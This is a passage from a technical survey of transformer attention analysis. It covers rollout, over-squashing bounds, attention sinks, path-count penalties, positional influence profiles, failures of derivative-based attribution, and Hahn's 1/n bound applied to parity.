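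With one head and s₁ = 1, the edge weights of the over-squashing bound form the matrix A + I. This is twice the matrix that rollout uses, so the bound and rollout give the tokens the same relative shares. Barbero and colleagues (2024) use this form, with suitable constants, to study how influence collapses onto the first token as the number of layers grows. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that rollout favours the initial tokens in models with a causal mask, though their own experiments used models without one.

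They also proposed an alternative, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow from each token to the output. The capacity of a path is its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. In the three-token example without the residual connection, the largest flows are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which are proportional to the path counts.

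### Reading one position or averaging them all

Some applications use a language model to turn a whole document into a single vector, for example for searching. They can take the vector at the last position or average the vectors at all positions. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, compared the two with a version of the over-squashing bound. If R is a matrix of combined path weights whose rows add up to one, as in rollout, the bounds for token *i* are

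last position: K · R(n, i)  average: (K/n) · ( R(1, i) + … + R(n, i) )

where n is the number of positions and K depends on the depth of the model. They argue that averaging is more robust because it draws on a whole column of the matrix instead of a single entry.

The bounds do not support this argument in general. For either read-out, the tokens' bounds add up to K, so averaging can raise some only by lowering others. The last token's vector affects only its own position, so averaging divides its bound by n. In the three-token example without the residual connection, averaging raises token 1's share from 61% to 79% and lowers token 3's from 11% to 4%.

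Averaging worked much better in practice. On the ArguAna search test, an ordinary Mistral-7B model scored 45.7 out of 100 with averaged vectors and 10.7 with the last vector. This is good evidence for averaging, but the difference is probably due to what the vectors contain, which neither bound describes. When a model predicts the next token, its last vector may depend heavily on how the document ends.

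### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

Repeated mixing can make different texts indistinguishable to a model. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues compared a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final representations of the two become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. When they tested the language model Gemma 7B on strings of ones, the difference was close to the limit of the model's numerical precision at about 50 ones. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the representations further apart.

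Language models may limit this mixing by attending to a token that contributes very little. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. This token is usually a meaningless marker that opens every text. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker's value vector, which is what the head passes on, was the smallest, so attending to the marker leaves the representation almost unchanged.

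The path weights show how a sink can reduce sensitivity to other tokens. This example again uses three tokens, two layers and one head, with edge weights from the matrix A + I. In the second row below, positions 2 and 3 place 80% of their attention on token 1 and spread the rest evenly over the other positions they can attend to.

| Attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.28 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
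| 80% on token 1 | 2.56 | 0.23 | 1.21 |

The total is 4 in both rows, but the sink moves much of it to token 1. If token 1 is the same marker in every text, sensitivity to it does no harm. The bound for a change in token 2 falls by three quarters.

Rollout is misleading for such a head. If every position places 80% of its attention on the first token in every layer, rollout assigns that token 40% of the influence on the last position after one layer and more than 99% after ten. But the token may have contributed almost nothing, because rollout leaves out the size of its value vector.

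To test the effect of the sink, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and replaced "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They measured how much the representations changed at each position and layer, with and without the opening marker. Without the marker, the attention patterns were much smoother and the new word affected the representations much more.

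The experiment fits their explanation, but it used one replacement in one text, and removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. Their own small models, with about 120 million parameters, suggest that it does. In a model trained with the marker always at the start, removing it lowered the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had largely stopped working. Similar damage could explain some of the extra spread in Gemma. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks in 65% of its heads, on whatever token came first, and reached a loss of 2.70.

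Barbero and colleagues also predicted that larger models would need stronger sinks. They checked this in the Llama 3.1 family by measuring attention over the first 64 tokens of 170 texts:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with an average of over 80% of their attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

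The trend is in the predicted direction, but the three models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so we cannot tell from them which of these is responsible.

Barbero and colleagues also predicted that training on longer texts would produce stronger sinks, and experiments with the small models confirmed this. Sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer texts, while the prediction losses stayed similar. But the over-squashing bound alone does not imply this result, because the total path weight at a position is the same for every text length. The prediction also depends on a separate finding they cite, that attention inevitably spreads out more as the context grows.

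### Penalising paths during training

Path counts can also help to shape a model while it learns. *SPARTAN* (2024) introduced this idea for a transformer that predicts how the objects in a scene will change from one moment to the next. For each pair of objects, each layer randomly decides whether to keep the connection, with a probability that depends on the pair's attention score. The result is a matrix Bₗ of zeros and ones for layer *l*. Adding the identity matrix for the residual connections and multiplying gives the path matrix

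P = (B_M + I) · … · (B₁ + I)

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of paths from object *j* to object *i*. Training penalises the total number of paths along with the prediction error, which encourages the model to drop unnecessary connections. Because the penalty counts whole paths, it includes indirect influence, where one object affects another through a third. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same penalty to a model that generates trajectories from a set of parameters.

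An entry of zero is much more informative than a nonzero path count. If *j* has no path to *i*, its content cannot reach *i* through these layers, whatever the smoothness constants are. But the connections depend on the objects, so replacing *j* could open a path. The guarantee therefore covers only changes that leave the connections as they are.

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) used the path matrix to train programs that play video games. A program may learn to rely on irrelevant details, such as the background of a level, and then fail on levels where those details differ. A common remedy is a separate network that hides parts of the picture, but that network may also fail on new levels. Horsch and colleagues instead remove connections inside the attention layers. In the first layer, the decision to keep a connection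 depends only on the two parts of the picture it joins, so changes elsewhere in the picture cannot affect the decision.

Their penalty lets them choose how many paths remain:

penalty = ( target fraction − active paths / possible paths )²

They set the target to 5% and trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They tested the programs on 100 other levels. Across the benchmark, the method did significantly better than both standard training and masking the picture. The improvement was large in *dodgeball*, where the right move usually depends on only a small part of the scene.

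A target of 5% of the paths is less strict than it may seem. With three layers, keeping a random 37% of the connections in each layer would leave about 5% of the paths, if we ignore the residual connections. The target also doesn't guarantee that the program ignores any part of the picture. With 64 inputs and three attention layers that feed a single output, there are more than 17 million paths, and 5% of them is nearly 900,000, enough to connect every input to the output.

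## What summed paths say about token position

In a causal attention model, earlier tokens have more paths to the output, and the gap widens with every layer. With enough layers, a score that sums attention weights along these paths assigns nearly all the influence to the first token. The outputs of trained models, however, are on average most sensitive to tokens near the beginning and the end of the text. A score that includes the residual connections at a realistic strength comes close to this U-shaped profile, but it describes an average over many texts, not any particular prompt.

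### Collapse onto the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that attention rollout without the residual connection converges to the first token as layers are added. The first position can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If the attention scores are bounded, the softmax makes every other position place at least some fixed weight ε > 0 on the first token. Each layer therefore moves at least a fraction ε of the remaining weight to the first token, and after M layers all the other tokens together have at most (1 − ε)^M of the weight.

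Token content affects the speed of the collapse but not the outcome. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens also only slows the collapse. With 1,000 tokens and a window that reaches 100 positions back, the first token has no path to the last position in fewer than ten layers, but its share still tends to 1 as more layers are added.

If a real model's output depended only on the first token, which is often the same marker in every text, the model would make the same prediction whatever followed. The theorem leaves out the residual connections in real transformers.

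### The effect of the residual connection

In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and even attention, rollout with half the weight on the residual connection gave the tokens shares of 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, so the first and last tokens had larger shares than the middle one. This pattern does not last in deeper models if every layer gives attention the same weight. The table shows the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 in deeper versions of the example.

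| Layers | Attention only | Attention weight 1/2 | Attention weight 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% | 7%, 6%, 87% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0% | 90%, 8%, 2% | 30%, 19%, 50% |
| 100 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 1%, 0.1% |

A residual connection of fixed strength delays the collapse without preventing it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore let the strength vary from layer to layer. Layer *t* mixes the identity matrix I with a matrix Aₜ that describes how attention moves information between positions:

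Rₜ = (1 − λₜ) · I + λₜ · Aₜ

The mixing weight λₜ lies between 0 and 1, and the rollout is the product of these matrices. Setting every λₜ to 1 gives Wu and colleagues' attention-only version, and setting them all to 1/2 gives Abnar and Zuidema's original rollout.

The rollout collapses, with the first token's share tending to 1, if the sum of the mixing weights λ₁ + λ₂ + … is infinite. If the sum is finite, every position keeps some of its own weight however many layers there are. The proof is close to the one for attention alone. A layer with mixing weight λₜ moves at least a fraction ελₜ of the remaining weight to the first token, so the remaining weight tends to 0 when the sum is infinite. The last position keeps at least a fraction 1 − λₜ of its weight at each layer, and the product of these fractions stays above 0 when the sum is finite and no λₜ equals 1. If some λₜ does equal 1, the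 proof also needs the weight that the position places on itself.

In the three-token example, mixing weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Even after infinitely many layers, the first, second and third tokens have shares of 31%, 22% and 47%. Mixing weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. The first token's share is then 83% after 100 layers and approaches 100% as more layers are added.

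The theorem assumes limits on the query, key and value matrices and on any positional adjustment to the scores, which together keep every attention weight above ε. It cannot classify a real model, because a real model has finitely many layers and the sum of their mixing weights is always finite. Its bound for a finite number of layers is also weak. With 256 tokens, ε cannot exceed 1/256. If 32 layers each have a mixing weight of 0.1, the bound then allows the tokens after the first to keep up to 99% of the weight. This puts almost no constraint on the profile, which has to be calculated from the product itself.

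### What pushes influence towards either end

Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three architectural forces that shape the profile at a finite depth:

- The causal mask favours early tokens. Each additional layer increases, or at least never reduces, the combined share of the first *k* tokens, for every *k*.
- Strong residual connections favour recent tokens. Lowering the mixing weights never increases the combined share of the first *k* tokens.
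- Positional encodings, the parts of a model that represent word order, favour recent tokens if they raise the attention scores of nearby positions.

The proofs require that later positions place no more of their attention on the first *k* tokens than earlier positions do. This condition held almost exactly for the averaged attention matrices in the experiments. In models with rotary encodings, 0.42% of the comparisons violated it, by very small amounts.

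Wu and colleagues had already calculated how the causal mask competes with one positional encoding, ALiBi, which subtracts *m* times the distance from each attention score. Without residual connections, the summed weight of a token at distance *d* is roughly proportional to

C(M − 1 + d, d) · e^(−md)

The first factor is the number of paths through M layers, and the second is the penalty for distance, which is the same along every path. The product is largest at a distance of (M − 1)/(e^m − 1). At m = 0.8 and 32 layers, the profile has a single peak about 25 tokens before the last one, and adding layers moves the peak towards the beginning of the text.

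The three forces do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens in which position 3 places 98% of its attention on token 2, and position 2 places 99% on itself. With a total mixing weight of 2 spread over very many layers, the tokens' shares of influence are 2%, 84% and 14%. The middle token has the most influence, although the example satisfies the conditions of their propositions.

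### Comparison with trained models

To apply the rollout to a real model, Herasimchyk and colleagues measure the mixing weight from the sizes of the vectors in each layer:

λ = ( ‖new‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old‖ ) / ( 2 · ‖new‖ )

Here "old" and "new" are the representations before and after the layer adds the attention output, with all positions taken together. The formula averages the attention output's norm and the change it makes to the representation's norm, then divides by the new norm. Suppose the old representation has norm 10 and the attention output has norm 2. If they point in the same direction, the new norm is 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles, λ is 0.11, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0.

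They tested ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text, making 30 settings. For each 256-token prompt, they computed the norm of the derivative of the predicted token's probability with respect to each embedding. They averaged these norms over the prompts (1,000 in the main collection) and divided by the total to get one influence profile per setting.

They then measured how far each rollout was from this profile. The distance is the average number of positions that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, divided by the text's length. A distance of 0.09, for example, is about 23 positions in a 256-token text.

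| Rollout | Mean distance from derivative profiles (30 settings) | Mean distance from blank-out profiles (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Attention weight 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured attention weight | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last column instead measures influence with the blank-out test, which sets one embedding at a time to zero and measures the change in the logit of the originally predicted token. The average profiles from derivatives and from blanking were only 0.06 apart, so the result does not depend on using derivatives. However, a zero vector is not the embedding of a real token, and swapping one real token for another could have a different effect.

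The new rollout would look less impressive against a less extreme baseline. The older rollouts put almost all the influence on the first token, so their distance of about 0.6 mostly reflects how far along the text the average unit of influence lies. A flat profile, with an equal share for every token, would be between about 0.12 and 0.27 from a profile centred that far along. The measured weights clearly fix the collapse onto the first token, but any profile that avoided this collapse would achieve some of the same improvement. The new rollout's distance ranges from 0.02 to 0.19 across individual settings, so it is very accurate for some models and only roughly right for others.

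The formula for the mixing weight also matters. A simpler formula divides the norm of the attention output by the sum of that norm and the norm of the old representation. Using it raised the mean distance on the main text collection from 0.10 to 0.24. It did better for three of the five ALiBi models and worse for all five models with rotary encodings. Neither formula has parameters fitted to the influence profiles.

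On texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured weights still gave the best match for all ten models, with distances of 0.04 to 0.16. But for three of the ALiBi models, the half-weight rollout was almost as close. For BLOOM-7B1, the distance was 0.14 with the measured weights and 0.15 with the half-weight rollout.

### Approximations in the averaged rollout

Herasimchyk and colleagues average each layer's matrix over the texts and then multiply the averages. An exact average would require a separate rollout for every text, and their shortcut ignores how the layers' matrices vary together from text to text. Within each layer, they also average the mixing weight separately from the attention matrix. Together, the two shortcuts changed the profile by a distance of at most 0.0064, far less than the remaining gap between the rollout and the measurements.

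They simplify the attention matrices much more drastically. For the ALiBi models, they delete the content of the tokens so that the weights depend only on position. Rotary encodings rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so removing the content would also remove the positional signal. For models with these encodings, they instead average the contributions that tokens actually make to the attention output, including the effect of the value and output matrices. The rollout for these models therefore reflects both their design and what the attention heads learned in training.

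The rollout leaves out the feedforward networks and has no separate term for layer normalisation, which may favour recent tokens by itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite *LayerNorm induces recency bias in transformer decoders* (Junu Kim and colleagues, 2026), which derives such a preference in the second layer's attention scores, using a simplified model with very long vectors. That result concerns the scores in one layer, not a token's total effect on the output, so we cannot use it to determine how much of the rise at the end of the profile comes from normalisation.

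Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. They used the rollout, with measurements from the unmodified models, to predict whether the shares of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would rise or fall. All 24 estimated changes went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B with a factor of 0.8, the share of the last 26 tokens rose by 2.2 percentage points instead of the predicted 5.3. The prediction held the attention matrices fixed, but in the real model they change when the attention outputs are scaled.

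### Position profiles before training

Mixing weights measured in trained models reflect both design and learning, so the two effects can't be separated from those weights alone. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) raises this objection and studies transformers with random parameters instead. Random query and key vectors produce scores close to zero, so each position spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can attend to. Chowdhury derives exact formulas for this case, using the same mixing weight α in every layer. The three-token example with even attention and α = 1/2 is a small instance of this case.

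In a long text, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the length, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence at *x* is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

where 1 would correspond to an equal share. With one layer the density is 1 everywhere. With more layers it rises without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end.

Residual connections turn this into a weighted sum over the number *r* of layers in which a path uses attention and not the direct copy:

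Σ C(H, r) · α^r · (1 − α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!, summed over r from 1 to H

The remaining case, r = 0, is the path that uses the direct copy in every layer. It starts at the last token and gives that token an extra share of (1 − α)^H. The right-hand side of the U is therefore a spike at the last token rather than a gradual rise.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" in which influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!. This is true of the attention-only formula, which at 24 layers gives a density of about 10⁻²⁶ halfway through the text. The full formula gives about 0.0001 at α = 1/2 and 0.46, nearly half of an equal share, at α = 0.1. The height of the spike also varies widely, with the last token's extra share falling from 8% at α = 0.1 to less than a ten-millionth at α = 1/2. Causal masking and residual connections always produce these two features, but the mixing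 weight determines whether they form a noticeable U.

An untrained Qwen2-0.5B model, with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, matched the formula closely. With α fitted, the rank correlation was 0.99 and the distance between the profiles was 0.02. Removing the rotary encodings made almost no difference. The experiment measured the derivative of the sum of all the logits rather than the full Jacobian norm.

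The trained version of the same model kept high sensitivity at both ends of the text, and the ratio between the highest and lowest values grew from about 100 to about 1,000. The spike at the last token spread over the final 10–15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model showed spikes at the joins that the untrained model did not. The broad shape existed before training, but this does not prove that the same mechanism maintains it afterwards.

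Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, using a model with continuous depth. They prove that the causal mask can amplify sensitivity to early tokens, and that the residual connection can carry an existing sensitivity to late positions back to the input. Neither effect guarantees a U-shape, in which both ends of the input have more influence than the middle. They give sufficient conditions for a U-shape, but one would have to check them for each model.

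Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of output. Chowdhury looks at the prediction after the last token. Before tracing back through any layer, all the sensitivity is at the last position, and the residual connection preserves some of it there. Huan and Yuan use a loss averaged over the predictions at every position, so the sensitivity does not start entirely at the last one. They tested their analysis only in small simulations.

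### How sensitivity falls with distance

The gradual decline of influence away from the last token appears to be learned. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) measured how sensitive predictions are to small changes in earlier embeddings, in trained Pythia models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Over the range tested, the median sensitivity at distance *r* was close to

γ + β · (r + 1)^(−p)

with *p* between about 0.7 and 0.9, where γ is a constant floor. This power law fitted much better than an exponential. It persisted when the tokens were in random order, even though the models then predicted poorly, but models with random parameters did not show it. That is compatible with Chowdhury's formula, in which influence drops abruptly from the last token to the one before it.

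A power law leaves much more influence at long distances than the exponential decay of state-space models with a fixed decay factor. With *p* = 0.8 and no floor, sensitivity at distance 99 is 2.5% of its value at distance 0, whereas in a chain with a decay factor of 0.9 it would fall to 0.003%. Because *p* is below 1, the many distant tokens also add up to a large share of the total. If every token in a text of 2,048 tokens had exactly the median sensitivity for its distance, the tokens before the last 100 would have 56% of the total.

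A median describes the typical token at each distance, so it can miss a few tokens with very large effects. Sorting by distance can also hide the first token's advantage. When a profile combines many output positions, the first token is at a different distance from each, so its influence is spread along the whole curve.

### What an average profile says about one prompt

Average profiles of contribution by position can be very stable even though individual tokens differ. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through eight texts, so that each word appeared at every position in the window. They scored the contribution of each position's representation at every layer, using derivatives along a line from zero embeddings to the real ones. In all four models, the average profiles from different texts correlated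 above 0.99, and so did those from a text with its words scrambled.

Content words such as nouns and verbs had relatively more importance at the beginning of the window than function words such as "the" and "of", which had relatively more at the end. A profile averaged over all words is therefore slightly wrong for both groups.

Rahimi and colleagues also found that the preference for recent positions grows with depth, until the final layer assigns nearly everything to the last word. The model can still use earlier words at that point because the vector at the last position already contains information from them.

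An average can also have a shape that no individual prompt has. Suppose each prompt contains one fact at a random position, and the model's answer depends only on that fact. Influence then spikes at one position in each prompt, but the average over prompts is flat. If the fact is at the beginning of some prompts and the end of the others, the average is U-shaped, even though no single prompt has influential tokens at both ends.

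Herasimchyk and colleagues average the raw derivatives before dividing by the total, so each prompt counts in proportion to the size of its derivatives. They differentiate a probability, which barely responds to small changes when it is close to 1, so prompts on which the model is almost certain contribute little. The agreement with the blank-out profiles, which use logits, suggests that this weighting did not distort the overall shape much.

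Errors on individual tokens may also cancel in an average. The derivative and blank-out profiles agreed closely, whereas Jin and colleagues found only weak rank correlations between a derivative-based score and replacement effects within single prompts. An average profile gives a reasonable guess about a token's influence when only its position is known. It can also serve as a baseline, since a token with far more influence than is usual for its position probably has it because of its content, but it cannot identify which of two particular tokens determined an answer.

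### Retrieval from the middle of a context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near the beginning or end, an effect called "lost in the middle". The accuracy curve resembles the U-shaped influence profile, but Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the question of whether one causes the other to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the Jacobian norm measures retrieval accuracy.

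Sensitivity does not measure how accurately a model uses a token. If a small change to the embedding of a fact in the middle of the input hardly changes the output, the model may not be using the fact, or it may be identifying the fact so reliably that the change makes no difference. A model can also be highly sensitive to the first token without extracting useful information from it.

The retrieval effect also varies in ways that a fixed design alone cannot explain. According to Rahimi and colleagues, its strength and shape depend on the model, the task and the context length, and some models favor only recent text. In Wang and colleagues' retrieval test, the transformer Mistral-7B was about equally accurate wherever the statement appeared, although it has both a causal mask and residual connections.

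Training data can produce or remove the U-shaped bias towards the first and last items, at least in small networks. Wu and colleagues trained attention-only networks to find the label of a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items but did not show a U-shape. Two-layer networks with positional encodings showed a U-shape when the match in training was always first or last, and learned to favour the middle when it was always in the middle.

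Some evidence suggests that positional preferences in attention harm retrieval. Hsieh and colleagues (2024), cited by Chowdhury, estimated the part of a model's attention that depends only on position and corrected for it. The models then made better use of the middle of the context. This supports a role for attention bias in trained models, but it does not show that the bias comes from summed paths. A more direct test would alter the mixing weights, check that the influence profile changes as predicted, and measure retrieval at each position. In their scaling experiment, Herasimchyk and colleagues did the first two but did not measure retrieval.

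## Replacing a whole token: where small-change reasoning fails

A token cannot change by a small amount. Changing "north" to "south" in a prompt moves the embedding from one row of the embedding table to another, and the model never processes the points in between. The smoothness constant behind absolute influence covers such jumps, but a derivative describes only small changes. In the four situations below, the derivative, the bound and the replacement effect differ for different reasons. Embeddings are single numbers except where noted.

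### Saturation

Layer normalisation can make an output almost flat on both sides of a steep jump. Suppose a token's embedding is the number *s*, and the model normalises the vector (*s*, −*s*). The mean is 0 and the variance is s², so the first entry becomes

s / √(s² + ε)

where ε is the small number that implementations add to the variance. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the result is almost exactly 1 for a token with *s* = 1 and almost exactly −1 for a token with *s* = −1. Replacing the first token with the second therefore changes the output by 2. The derivative at *s* = 1 is only 0.00001, which gives an estimated change of 0.00002 over the distance of 2.

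The curve is steepest at *s* = 0, where its slope is 316, so the bound allows a change of up to 632. The bound is true but uninformative, because the output stays between −1 and 1 and so can change by at most 2.

Averaging the derivative along the line between the two embeddings, as Lu and colleagues did for nouns, gives the exact change in principle, but in practice it is easy to miss the steep part of the line. If we divide the line from 1 to −1 into 50 equal intervals and average the derivatives at their midpoints, the result accounts for a change of only 0.1.

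### Redundancy

Suppose a prompt states the same fact twice. Let *a* be 1 if the first copy is present and 0 if another token has replaced it, and define *b* the same way for the second copy. Suppose the model computes the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. With both copies present, the output is 1, and its derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are both 0. Replacing either copy leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.

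Each copy has an absolute influence of 1, so the bound permits a change of 1 where the actual change is 0. The bound is true, but it only indicates whether a token could matter for some values of the other tokens. For example, copy *a* would matter if copy *b* were missing. An auditor who deletes sentences one at a time and keeps only those with a measurable effect would discard both copies.

If the dependency graph stays the same, the bounds for single tokens also add up to a valid bound for a group, because we can replace the tokens one after another. Here the bounds add up to 2, which is above the actual change of 1. The effects of replacing each token alone add up to 0, which underestimates the change.

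Redundancy can involve many tokens. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the majority function, which is 1 if a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. In a string of 101 bits with 60 ones, changing any one bit leaves the answer the same, but turning ten ones into zeros changes it. A single bit can change the answer only if the string has 50 or 51 ones, so in about 84% of 101-bit strings no single change has any effect.

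### Interaction

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. A model can compute it as |a − b|, which has a smoothness constant of 1. Changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if *b* is 0 and lowers it by 1 if *b* is 1. If both values of *b* are equally common, the average effect is 0.

The bound of 1 equals the size of every replacement effect, but it does not give the direction, which depends entirely on the other token. A single signed score for *a* would not give the direction either unless it also specified *b*. Negation in language is similar. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its meaning, but whether the new statement is true depends on the rest of it.

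### A changed graph

In top-K attention, a position attends only to the K tokens with the highest scores. Suppose K = 1 and each embedding consists of a score and a value. The position then copies the value of the highest-scoring token. If token 1 has score 1.0 and value 0, and token 2 has score 0.9 and value 10, the output is 0. Replacing token 2 with a token that has score 1.1 and the same value changes the embedding by 0.2, but the output jumps from 0 to 10.

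In the original dependency graph, token 2 has no path to the output, so its absolute influence is 0 and the bound for this replacement is also 0. The replacement does change the output, so the bound is wrong here. The lemma is still correct, because it assumes that the graph stays the same, and this replacement changes it. Including every possible edge in the graph would not help, because top-K attention has no finite smoothness constant. Replacements that change the graph may be common, since Ram and colleagues think it fair to assume that most realistic problems call for graphs that depend on the input.

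Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that fixing some tokens can remove the influence of most others under hard attention, where each head attends to a single position. For any such transformer and a long string of bits, we can fix 10% of the bits so that the output depends on only a limited number of the rest, and this number does not grow with the length of the string. The fixed bits get such high attention scores that the heads attend to almost nothing else.

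### The order-1/n bound

Softmax attention never closes a connection completely, but each connection can become very weak in a long text. Hahn used this to limit the effect of any single token. If we replace one token in a text of *n* tokens, the final representation at the read-out position moves by at most a constant divided by *n*. The replaced token must not be the one at the read-out position, whose residual connection would preserve the change. The argument also requires several conditions:

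- Every position can attend to every other, with no causal mask.
- The number of layers and the parameters stay the same as the text gets longer.
- The representations stay bounded, which keeps every attention score between −A and A for some number A.
- The function that updates each position after attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

A token receives the largest possible attention weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A. That weight is

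1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−2A))

which is less than e^(2A)/(n − 1). In the first layer, the representation at the replaced token's own position may change by a fixed amount, but the other positions change only by an amount of order 1/n. In the next layer, each of those positions receives the large change with a weight of order 1/n. It also receives many small changes of order 1/n, with weights that add up to at most one. The total is again of order 1/n. Further layers increase the constant but not the rate.

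Hahn's printed proof leaves out the change in the attention weights, but the result still holds. The replaced token has a weight of order 1/n before and after the replacement, and the scores of the other tokens shift by only order 1/n. The change in the weights therefore shifts the average by only order 1/n.

The constant may be too large for the bound to be useful in practice. If A = 5, one token can receive 96% of a position's attention among 1,001 tokens, and still 18% among 100,001.

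A causal mask slows the decline slightly, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. In two layers with even attention and no residual connections, the first of 1,000 tokens has a combined path weight of 0.0075, compared with 0.001 without the mask.

### Parity and the lost margin

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. It extends exclusive-or to any number of tokens, so changing any single bit changes the answer. Under the conditions of the 1/n bound, however, the model's outputs for two strings that differ in one bit become more alike as the strings get longer.

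Hahn concluded that such a transformer cannot model parity well on long strings. In his setting, the model predicts the next symbol of a string that may end only after an even number of ones. The transformer's average prediction loss approaches that of a model that ignores the preceding symbols. A recurrent network can avoid this problem by keeping the current parity in its hidden state and flipping it at every 1.

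The bound limits the model's confidence, not its accuracy. An output slightly above zero for every odd string and slightly below zero for every even one would still classify them all correctly. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that does this:

1. The first attention layer averages over the string, which gives k/n for a string with *k* ones.
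2. The feedforward network uses this average to mark position *k*.
3. Two heads in the second layer check whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives somewhat more attention to odd positions and the other to even positions.

If *n*, which includes one extra marker token, is even, the output is

± 2 · tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign for odd strings. Here *c* is a positive number that determines how strongly the two heads favour their positions. Their implementation classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, although its probabilities were close to one half for long strings.

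Layer normalisation can restore the lost margin. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that turns the output *s* into the vector (*s*, −*s*), padded with zeros, and normalises it. Apart from the padding, this layer computes the function from the saturation example. The table shows its effect on the output for an odd string when *c* = 1.

| n | Original output | Normalised, ε = 10⁻⁵ | Normalised, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
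| 10 | 0.015 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.00048 | 1 |

With ε = 0, normalisation scales any nonzero output up to full size, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and Hahn's argument no longer applies. Any positive ε restores the bound, and Chiang and Cholak note that every implementation they know of uses one. In their tests, normalisation with a positive ε made the model more confident, but its confidence still fell as the strings got longer.

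The bound also covers a much easier task, reporting the first bit of a string. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on strings of various lengths and tested them on 1,000-bit strings. Models trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than random guessing, because the attention they had learned to place on the first position was too weak to stand out among 1,000 bits.

Multiplying every attention score by the logarithm of *n* solved this problem. If the first token has a score of 1 and the others have 0, its score becomes log *n* and its weight becomes n/(2n − 1), which is just over half at any length. The scores are no longer bounded as *n* grows, so the 1/n bound does not apply. With this change, the models classified the 1,000-bit strings perfectly, whatever length of string they had trained on.

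### Why sensitive functions need brittle parameters

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute parity, even though they had shown that suitable parameters exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty using the sensitivity of a function. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits for which flipping that bit alone would change the output. Its average over all strings of *n* bits is *n* for parity, roughly proportional to √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

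To compute a function with high average sensitivity, a transformer provably needs large parameters, strong magnification by layer normalisation, or both. For parity on inputs of length n, with parameters of a fixed size, the average squared magnification must grow roughly like √n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Strong magnification makes the model sensitive to small parameter errors. In the parity construction with *n* = 100, normalisation receives the vector (*s*, −*s*), where *s* is 0.00015 for odd strings and −0.00015 for even ones. If an error in one parameter adds 0.001 to the first entry, the first entry is larger than the second for both kinds of string. With ε = 0, the normalised output is then 1 in both cases, and the model classifies every string as odd. At *n* = 10, where *s* is 0.015 or −0.015, the same error changes no answers.

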